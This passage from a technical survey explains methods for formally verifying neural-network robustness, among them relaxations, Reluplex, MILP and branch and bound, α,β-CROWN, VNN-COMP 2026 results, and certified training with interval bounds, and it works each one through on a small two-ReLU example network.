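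Semidefinite methods are most useful for perturbations measured by Euclidean length. The set of allowed inputs is then a ball, and the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an MNIST image that is a factor of 28, and a method based on intervals has to allow for the extra space. SDP-CROWN encloses each layer's values in an axis-aligned ellipsoid and derives linear bounds from it, which it then propagates through the network. However, a weight matrix generally tilts the ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid around a thin, tilted one can be far too wide.

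Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape but replace the semidefinite condition with a stricter one that is easier to check, based on comparing each diagonal entry of a matrix with the other entries in its row. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without special regularisation, they report improvements in verified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. These results are for Euclidean perturbations. The ℓ∞ ball is already a box, so enclosing it in a box loses no precision at the input.

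### How far joint relaxations can go

Joint bounds over more neurons are tighter, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even unlimited computation does not always make them exact. They consider the strongest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of all the neurons in a layer together. This relaxation is exact for a network with one hidden layer, as the inequality between h1 and h2 illustrated, but it can be inexact for networks with more layers.

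Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with the outputs

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The input (−1, −1) gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which no input produces. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. This is at least 1 for every pair the first layer can produce, but 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

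Treating several adjacent layers jointly does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until the two parts of the network are too far apart for any joint constraint to cover both. This works against every relaxation that spans a fixed fraction of the network's depth, however close to 100%. A relaxation that spans the whole network is exact, but computing it is no easier than solving the original problem. They call this limit a "universal convex barrier" and have checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The proofs use networks built to make the relaxations fail, so they do not estimate the error on trained networks.

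Joint relaxations still have an advantage in principle over the triangle. Every continuous piecewise linear function on a bounded region, including max(x, y), can be written as a ReLU network that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly on that region. The general construction does not help with verification, because it adds layers that clip the output to its true range, and finding that range is the original problem. For max(x, y), however, the ordinary network y + ReLU(x − y) can be bounded exactly with the cutting plane given earlier.

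Splitting the inputs into smaller sets also makes joint relaxations exact. Mao and colleagues compare how many pieces different relaxations need when a verifier repeatedly splits on whether a ReLU is on or off. If the verifier stops only when exactness is guaranteed, single-neuron bounds require it to keep splitting until every neuron in a piece is stable. The strongest layer-by-layer bounds let it stop once the values that each layer can produce form a convex set, which may happen while some neurons are still unstable. A verifier using these bounds never needs more pieces than one using single-neuron bounds, and on one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer. Each piece takes longer to bound, though, so it isn't always faster.

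## Deciding robustness exactly by case splitting

A relaxation fails to certify some robust inputs because it lets an unstable ReLU output values that are possible in neither its on state nor its off state. Fixing the ReLU as on or off makes its equation linear and removes this error, but the verifier must then solve two problems, one for each state. Most complete verifiers split cases this way. They differ in how long they delay splitting, which neuron they split, and how they bound the resulting cases.

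The example network, with h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and m = 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1, is robust at ε = 1.4 around x = 0, where its smallest margin is 0.8. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of only −0.29 on the margin, so it can't decide whether the network is robust.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, keeps the linear equations satisfied while changing the values of a few variables at a time until every variable is within its bounds. Katz and colleagues extended it to ReLUs in their solver Reluplex. The solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input implies, then repairs the mismatch by changing one to match the other. A repair can violate another constraint, which the solver repairs next. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated repairs have failed.

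To test robustness in the example, the solver looks for an x between −1.4 and 1.4 with m ≤ 0. One possible run begins like this:

| x | h1 | h2 | m | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | m should be at most 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | h2 should be ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | h1 should be ReLU(1.7) = 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 2.4 | m should be at most 0 |

Bringing m back to 0 would now require h2 = 0.44, but h2 cannot exceed 0.4 in this ball. After some more repairs fail, the solver splits on h2. If h2 is off, then m = 2·h1 + 1, which is at least 1. If h2 is on, then x is at least 1 and x + 0.5 is at least 1.5, so h1 is on too, and m = 12 − 8x, which is at least 0.8. Neither case allows m ≤ 0, so the network is robust, and the solver did not need to split on h1.

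Repairs alone may go on forever. At ε = 1.6, where adversarial examples exist, the same sequence takes x through 1.2, 1.44 and 1.488, getting closer to 1.5 but never reaching it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that some splits may be necessary to guarantee that the algorithm stops, although in many cases it finishes without them.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on aircraft networks from a prototype system called ACAS Xu. The system has 45 networks, each with five outputs, one per turn advisory, and it gives the advisory with the lowest output. The usual benchmark has ten safety properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds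 per query, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware, including GPUs, accounts for part of that improvement.

### Mixed-integer programming with tight bounds

Tjeng and colleagues give the whole encoding to a commercial MILP solver, which splits on the 0-1 variables itself. Their main contribution is the preprocessing, which starts by computing interval bounds for each neuron. If these show that the neuron is stable, they stop there, because a tighter bound would not change its encoding. Otherwise they solve a linear program for the upper bound and, if that is still positive, another for the lower bound. They call this progressive bound tightening. The same bounds can eliminate rival labels, since a label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest can never win.

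They removed the ideas one at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives average times per image for an MNIST network trained on Wong and Kolter's bounds, at ε = 0.1.

| Change to the method | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 0% |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 0% |
| Bounds for all valid images instead of the ball | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 0.47% |
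| One constant M instead of separate L and U | 4,465 s | 133 s | 3% |

The third row excludes a one-time hour of computation for bounds that can be reused for every image. In the last row, M is the larger of −L and U, a simplification that several earlier MILP verifiers used. This makes M larger than necessary, which loosens the solver's first relaxation.

With all its techniques in use, the method spent almost all its time computing bounds. The solver explored no search nodes for at least half of the images. Checking the full test set of 10,000 images took about ten hours on eight processors. In the search for nearest adversarial examples on small MNIST networks, the method was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, though Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another paper instead of measuring them on the same machine.

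The method also narrowed the known range of failure rates on larger networks:

| Network | ε | Failures PGD finds | Proved range | Best earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none given |
| MNIST, trained on a semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |

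The residual network has 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any network that a complete verifier had handled before, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network mislabels 72.93% of the images even without a perturbation. The solver did much worse on the last network in the table, where an incomplete semidefinite verifier certified 372 images that the solver could not settle within 20 minutes. Under a time limit, a complete method can therefore prove less than an incomplete one on some inputs.

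### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Reluplex, the MILP solvers and several other complete verifiers are all forms of branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write the algorithm out in its general form. It keeps a list of cases, which at first holds only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

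1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin with an incomplete verifier.
2. If the bound is positive, the case contains no adversarial example, so drop it.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron, and put the case back on the list twice, once with the neuron on and once with it off.

If the list becomes empty, the input is robust. If every ReLU in a case has a fixed state and an exact linear program still finds a margin of zero or less, the program's solution is a real adversarial example. Verifiers usually find adversarial examples before the search, by running gradient attacks.

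The result depends on which neuron the algorithm splits on, and on whether it then updates the bounds of the others. For the example at ε = 1.4, the triangle relaxation gives:

| Split | Bound when the neuron is off | Bound when it is on |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| h1, keeping the old bounds on h2 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| h1, with new bounds on h2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Splitting on h2 proves robustness. Splitting on h1 alone does not help, because the relaxation's false solution is at x = −0.5, where the input to h1 is exactly zero and the conditions of both cases hold. Recomputing the bounds on h2 in each case removes this point. When h1 is off, x is at most −0.5, so h2 must be off and the margin is 1. When h1 is on, x lies between −0.5 and 1.4, and the input to h2 lies between −1.5 and 0.4 instead of between −2.4 and 0.4. The smaller triangle gives h2 ≤ (4/19)·(x + 0.5), and the margin is at least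 0.8. Updating bounds after every split takes time that a verifier could instead use for more splits.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting the ball at x = 0 gives bounds of 1 on the left half and 0.8 on the right, which is again a proof. This works well when the network has only a few inputs, but for an image with 784 pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

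Bosman and colleagues reuse the tree of cases from a finished MILP search to warmstart a similar one, for instance with a different ε. In the example, the bound is 12 − 8ε when h2 is on and 1 at any radius when h2 is off, so the proof for ε = 1.4 extends to every radius below 1.5 without any new search. Bosman and colleagues report that reuse reduced the running time in most of their experiments and settled some queries that timed out when solved from scratch. Their open-source solver is not among the fastest for this purpose, so the benefit for leading verifiers is unknown.

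### Adding splits to bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every case is slow. Bound propagation is much faster and can process many cases at once on a GPU, but its basic form uses only one of the two constraints that a split adds. Fixing h1 as off adds the constraints h1 = 0 and x + 0.5 ≤ 0. Bound propagation uses the first but ignores the second, so it still minimises over the whole ball.

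β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, adds the missing condition by giving each split its own multiplier β ≥ 0. Take the case with h1 off, and keep the old upper line for h2. Basic bound propagation gives

m ≥ −1 − (10/7)·x,

which is lowest at x = 1.4, where it equals −3. That x does not even belong to the case. For every x that does, β·(x + 0.5) is zero or negative, so adding it to the right-hand side leaves a valid bound:

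m ≥ −1 − (10/7)·x + β·(x + 0.5).

With β = 10/7 the terms in x cancel, and the bound rises from −3 to −0.29, the same value the linear program gave.

The same device tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. In this case the input to h2 satisfies

x − 1 ≤ x − 1 − γ·(x + 0.5) for every γ ≥ 0,

and γ = 1 gives an upper bound of −1.5. So h2 is off as well, and the margin is 1.

Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, just as every allowed choice of the slopes α does in α-CROWN. The verifier can therefore improve the α's and β's together by gradient ascent and stop as soon as the bound becomes positive. This combination, run on many cases in parallel, is the core of α,β-CROWN.

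### Cuts, clipping and learned clauses

Later additions to α,β-CROWN are designed to close cases earlier. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, such as h2 ≤ (4/19)·h1 in the example. It gives each one a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits, so the computation stays on the GPU. BICCOS obtains its cutting planes from the search. Once the verifier has proved that a combination of ReLU states contains no adversarial example, it can use an inequality excluding that combination to tighten the bounds on other cases.

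Clip-and-Verify, which was added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, shrinks the set of inputs the verifier has to check. In the example at ε = 1.4, bound propagation with α = 1 gives m ≥ (4/7)·x. An adversarial example needs m ≤ 0, so it could only lie where x ≤ 0, and the verifier can clip away the right half of the ball. In the left half, h2 is always off and the margin is at least 1, which completes the proof without any split. Ehlers used the same reasoning to tighten bounds but needed two linear programs per variable, whereas clipping needs only the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of α,β-CROWN report that clipping reduced both the problem size and the running time by over 50% on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

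NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, borrows clause learning from SAT solvers. When a case turns out to be impossible, NeuralSAT looks for the ReLU states responsible and records that they can't occur together. In the example, h1 is off only if x ≤ −0.5, and h2 is on only if −x ≤ −1. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1.5, which is false, so the verifier can record the clause "h1 is on or h2 is off" and discard every later case that violates it.

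Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proves in general that such a clause is valid whenever non-negative weights combine the inequalities into a contradiction. As in the dual proof of a bound, the weights also serve as a certificate. A clause applies to the rest of the search only if its proof doesn't depend on conditions specific to one case. The paper is purely theoretical. In practice, clause learning speeds up verification more when each clause involves fewer neuron states. A clause about two neurons rules out a quarter of all combinations, while a clause about twenty rules out fewer than one in a million.

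### Choosing which neuron to split

A good choice of split near the top of the search tree can avoid thousands of cases further down. The popular BaBSR rule uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the margin's lower bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the default in α,β-CROWN, uses that estimate only to shortlist candidates. It then computes the bounds for both cases of each candidate and picks the best. In the example, this computation would show that splitting on h2 raises the lower of the two bounds from −0.29 to 0.8.

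In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead instead of one, but only at the top of the tree, because each decision takes longer. Their score favours balanced splits because a proof has to close both sides. A split that settles the states of nine other neurons on one side and one on the other scores 9·1/(9 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.8, while a split that settles five on each side scores 5·5/(5 + 5 + 1) ≈ 2.3.

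In α,β-CROWN, lookahead reduced the average time on proofs that needed branching by 15% to 24%, depending on the network. It completed 413 such proofs, compared with 411 for FSB. In Marabou, its effect varied much more. Lookahead raised the number of problems solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47 on one set of 235, and the number solved with Marabou's own rule from 82 to 94 on another set of 120. On most of the MNIST networks, it changed the number solved by only a few in either direction.

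The 57% may be partly luck. When Davis and colleagues changed a depth setting from 5 to either 4 or 6, lookahead solved 36 problems instead of 47, and there is no obvious reason why 5 should be special. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. It increased Marabou's time on one from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, though it cut the time on a hard one from 538 seconds to 66.

Ren and colleagues instead save time by skipping intermediate cases. The lower bound usually rises as the search fixes more neurons, so they estimate how many splits will make it positive and jump there directly. For example, if the bound is −3 at the start and −2 after two splits, the estimate is six splits in total. Suppose the jump fixes neurons A, B and C as on, and the bound becomes positive. The verifier must still check the cases "A off", "A on, B off" and "A and B on, C off", but it has avoided computing bounds for "A on"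 and "A and B on". If it jumps too far, it has to go back and find where the bound first became positive.

The bound tends to rise but can fall, because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes in every case and can end up with slightly worse ones. On four of the five networks tested, the bound never fell along more than 97% of the paths through the tree, and on the fifth that share was 72%. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. Across 500 problems, the method, called BMiner, was on average 17% to 29% faster than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. On individual problems, it ranged from 45% faster to 17% slower. The experiments ran on eight-core machines. Skipping cases may save less time on a GPU, where α,β-CROWN is designed to bound many cases at once.

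### The 2026 competition

Results from different papers on verifiers are hard to compare because the networks, time limits and hardware vary. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, standardises all three. In 2026 the organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal price. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or adversarial example, got nothing for a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer, with no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others received proportionally less. A tool's total was the sum of its benchmark scores. The regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

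| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best approach is still bound propagation on a GPU combined with branch and bound.

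Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques, including α-CROWN's slopes and MILP solving, with its own GPU branch-and-bound solver. More than half of the 65-point gap between it and the winner comes from one benchmark of binarised traffic-sign networks, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. In the extended track, which added six benchmarks, Vibecheck was again second, with 574 points to 600. Research groups had spent years engineering previous tools, so Vibecheck's result suggests that an AI system can now do much of that work when the methods are already published. The project also had expert guidance, since Bak has built verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition.

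SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline. It searches for an adversarial example with PGD, then tries to find a proof with CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It solved 46% of the problems, but this figure makes the competition look easier than it was, because over half of its successes came from one benchmark of 1,080 small sentence classifier problems. Most of those problems have counterexamples that PGD finds easily. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple solved 32% of the problems and α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

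The two tools differ most in how many proofs they produce. On 200 problems with residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, both found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also produced 127 proofs, while SuperSimple produced none. Branch and bound probably accounts for most of that difference, but SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, and the benchmark's designers had removed every problem that CROWN alone could prove.

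Participants propose and vote on the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. The scores may therefore reflect performance on the kinds of problems verification researchers work on more than performance on networks in general use.

### What limits the size of networks

Tjeng and colleagues' measurements on MNIST at ε = 0.1 show how much more the number of unstable neurons matters than the size of the network:

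| Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Rival labels eliminated, of 9 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took nearly seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064. The second and third networks have identical architectures, but training on PGD examples left more than four times as many neurons unstable and made verification almost 40 times slower. The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain the differences in verification time. The first and last networks have about the same number, but on the last one the bounds never eliminated any rival labels.

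Unstable neurons can even make two networks that compute exactly the same function differ in difficulty. ReluSplitter, a tool used to create one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but stable neurons become unstable. One way to do this uses the identity

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t,

which replaces an always-on neuron with two neurons that are unstable whenever t lies inside the range of z.

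A larger ball makes more neurons unstable, but training can offset this. Tjeng and colleagues verified four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for its own radius. The average verification times were 3.5, 7.3, 5.1 and 5.1 seconds at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively.

Having few inputs helps too. One competition benchmark consists of networks with only two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and five tools solved all 32 of its problems.

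The number of parameters is therefore a misleading measure of which networks verifiers can handle. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Yet it proved only 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

The VGG-16 benchmark allowed an average of 20 minutes per problem, while the transformer benchmark allowed 100 seconds. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, although others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The transformer benchmark excluded the problems that simple bound propagation could prove. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to split than ReLUs. Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, and its softmax function is curved everywhere. Fixing a ReLU's state makes it exactly linear,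 but splitting a curve only makes each piece closer to linear, so some error remains however often the verifier splits.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal false proofs, because its designers excluded nearly every image for which an attack had succeeded. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, so its result on the transformers needs independent confirmation.

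Difficulty also depends on how close ε is to the true distance ρ. In the example, the smallest margin is 0.8 at ε = 1.4 but only 0.08 at ε = 1.49. Proving robustness at the larger radius requires a relaxation error below 0.08 in every remaining case, which usually takes more splits. This helps explain why a single query near ρ could delay the searches for exact distances by an hour.

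## Training networks that are robust and can be proved so

Training affects both how robust a network is and how hard that robustness is to prove. Robust training therefore aims to move adversarial examples farther from inputs and to make it easy to prove that none are nearby.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Robust training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, uses the worst loss in each image's perturbation ball instead:

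minimise over θ the average of max { loss(s(x′), y) : x′ in B(x, ε) },

where s(x′) is the network's list of scores and y is the correct label. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would need it for every image at every pass through the data. Practical methods replace it with something faster to compute.

### Adversarial training and certified training

Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by an attack such as PGD. Bastani and colleagues' fine-tuning was an early version that computed new examples once per round instead of at every step. The point lies in the ball, so its loss never exceeds the true maximum over the ball. Certified training uses an upper bound on that maximum, computed from proved lower bounds on the margins.

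With two labels, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The two-ReLU network has h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and m = 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1. At ε = 1.6 around x = 0, where it is not robust, the estimates of the worst loss are:

| Method | Smallest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack from x = 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Exact | −0.8 | 1.17 |
| Triangle relaxation | −1.06 | 1.36 |
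| Intervals | −5 | 5.01 |

The attack moves left and misses the failure at x = 1.6, which comes from the weight of −10 on h2. Training on the attack's point cannot repair that failure, because h2 is 0 there and changing the weight would not change the loss. The interval bound uses 0.6 for h2, so training on it pushes the weight towards zero. Once the weight reaches −1, the interval bound is 0.4, which proves that the network is robust at this radius. The true smallest margin is then 1, so the bound's error has fallen from 4.2 to 0.6.

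An attack with random starting points would find the failure in this example, and good attacks miss few failures on most image classifiers. The bigger problem with adversarial training is that it produces networks that verifiers can rarely certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples at ε = 2/255. The network withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 73.26% of test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. The network may well be robust on many of the remaining images, but verifiers cannot prove it in a reasonable time.

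### Training on the dual bound

Wong and Kolter trained networks using the lower bounds that their dual network computes for the margins. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, and it increases when a rival label's score rises relative to the correct label's. Replacing each margin with its lower bound therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Each step of the calculation, including the bounds L and U on the hidden neurons, is differentiable almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise this upper bound.

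They tested this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with ε = 0.1:

| Dataset and training | Test error | Error under PGD | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dual bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |

The bound proves nothing about the ordinary networks at this radius. Training networks on the bound brings it within three percentage points of the PGD result, but it also more than doubles the error on unperturbed Fashion-MNIST images.

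Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU, which Wong and Kolter estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Their method needs a separate pass for every input coordinate and every unstable neuron, and they considered this completely infeasible for full-sized photographs.

### Interval training

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, went back to the loosest and fastest bound. Their loss is

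κ · loss(s, y) + (1 − κ) · loss(ŝ, y),

where s contains the ordinary scores. In ŝ, the correct label has its interval lower bound and every rival its upper bound.

Earlier attempts at interval training had been unstable, and much of Gowal and colleagues' contribution was making it work. Their training starts with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, then slowly raises ε to its target and lowers κ to 1/2. They found that ε had to increase gradually. They also bound each margin directly instead of subtracting the bounds on two scores. Suppose the correct label scores h and its rival scores h − 1, with h between 0 and 5. The margin is always 1, but subtracting the separate bounds gives a lower bound of 0 − 4 = −4.

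On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with PGD and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. Interval training also gave a lower proved error at most radii. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, its proved error was 8.05%, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 67.96%, compared with 78.22% for Wong and Kolter's improved method. The tighter dual bound did better only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 46.11% against 49.98% for intervals.

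Intervals are nearly useless on most networks, but training on them produces networks for which they are fairly tight. Gowal and colleagues measured this by comparing the error that intervals alone can prove with the error that a MILP solver can prove on the same networks:

| Dataset | ε | Intervals | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
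| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

The speed of interval training also allowed the first useful proofs for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 the proved error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The network mislabelled 84.04% of unperturbed images, compared with 48.84% for an ordinary network.

According to Melis and colleagues, all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods are built on intervals. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) extends the use of intervals to small Mamba-type sequence models, with certificates that cover any number of repetitions of a perturbed context.

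### Why a looser bound can train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that networks trained with hBox, a relaxation strictly tighter than intervals, ended up with lower certified robustness than networks trained with intervals. It also proves that the highest certified accuracy achievable with a tighter relaxation is at least as high as with a looser one, because the best weights under the looser relaxation certify at least as many images under the tighter one. Gradient descent must therefore be finding worse weights when the relaxation is tighter.

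The paper explains this with two properties of relaxations, continuity and sensitivity to changes in the weights. The running example shows how a bound can be discontinuous if the bias 0.5 in h1 is replaced with a variable b and ε is set to 1.2. CROWN's smallest-area rule sets the lower line's slope to 0 when b is just below zero and to 1 when b is just above. As b crosses zero, the lower bound on the margin drops from −1 to −1.4, although increasing b can never reduce the true margin. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. The interval bound is −1 throughout.

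Sensitivity to the weights is a problem even for continuous bounds. Linear bound propagation, unlike interval propagation, uses upper lines whose slopes, U/(U − L), depend on all the weights in earlier layers. A small change in an early weight therefore affects the final bound in many ways, which can make the loss very hard to minimise in a deep network.

If optimisation is the obstacle, a smoother loss should let tighter relaxations perform as well as looser ones. De Palma cites work in which Balauca and colleagues smooth the loss with Gaussian noise for this purpose.

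### Penalising unstable neurons

Another approach keeps adversarial training and adds a penalty for unstable neurons, so that an exact solver has fewer cases to check. Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this for a MILP solver. In the example, the input to h1 ranges from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε, so a penalty could raise the bias from 0.5 to above ε, where h1 is always on and needs no 0-1 variable.

Verification times for Tjeng and colleagues' two MNIST networks differed almost 40-fold, which gives an idea of how much time such a reduction could save. That difference came from training on proved bounds, though, so it does not measure the effect of the penalty.

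Gowal and colleagues list the error rates that Xiao and colleagues obtained:

| Dataset | ε | Test error | Error under PGD | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.05% | 3.42% | 4.40% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.90% | 6.86% | 10.21% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.67% | 7.95% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 38.88% | 50.08% | 54.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 59.55% | 73.22% | 79.73% |

On MNIST, for networks trained with a penalty, the gap between accuracy under PGD attack and proved accuracy grows from one percentage point at ε = 0.1 to over eleven at ε = 0.3. With interval training, the gap at ε = 0.3 is only about two points. The penalty makes a network easier for the solver to verify but does not bound the loss, so, as Gowal and colleagues point out, it gives no meaningful measure of certified accuracy until someone runs the solver.

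A later method, IBP-R, penalises the area of the relaxations instead. The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU has area −L·U/2, which shrinks to zero as the neuron becomes stable. IBP-R works well at small radii. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 79.55% standard accuracy (the share of unperturbed images classified correctly) and 60.84% certified accuracy. At 8/255 it does much worse than other methods.

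### Mixing attacks with intervals

The attack loss is too low and the interval loss is usually much too high, so the most successful recent methods combine them. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

(1 − α) · (loss at the attack's point) + α · (interval loss).

At ε = 1.6 in the example, α = 0.1 gives 0.9 · 0.31 + 0.1 · 5.01 = 0.78, and α = 0.2 gives 1.25. The true worst loss is 1.17, so the average can be below or above it. CC-IBP, a similar method, averages the margins before computing the loss. With α = 0.1, the average margin is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−5) = 0.4 and the loss is 0.51.

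SABR applies interval bounds to a small box around a point found by an attack. The box is a fraction τ of the size of the full ball. If τ is 0.1 and the attack goes to the right-hand end of the ball, the box runs from 1.28 to 1.6. Interval bounds then give a margin of at least −1.44 and a loss of 1.65. If the attack goes left, both ReLUs are off throughout the box, so the loss is 0.31 and the failure goes undetected.

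De Palma and colleagues call such losses expressive because they rise continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as α or τ increases from 0 to 1. Losses between these two provide no guarantee, but this is harmless because the guarantee comes from verifying the network after training.

Such networks require more work from the verifier, however. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with and without branch and bound. At a radius of 2/255, the incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of test images, and the complete verifier, which uses branch and bound, certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. These networks therefore depend on exact verification for about 12 percentage points of their certified accuracy at the smaller radius.

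De Palma improved on these losses by adding a term that keeps the outputs of the new network's last hidden layer close to those of an adversarially trained teacher network, across the same mixture of attack and interval bounds. Adding this term to CC-IBP at 2/255 raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The teachers helped even though verifiers could prove almost nothing about them. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by a percentage point and certified accuracy barely changed.

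### Certified accuracy in 2026

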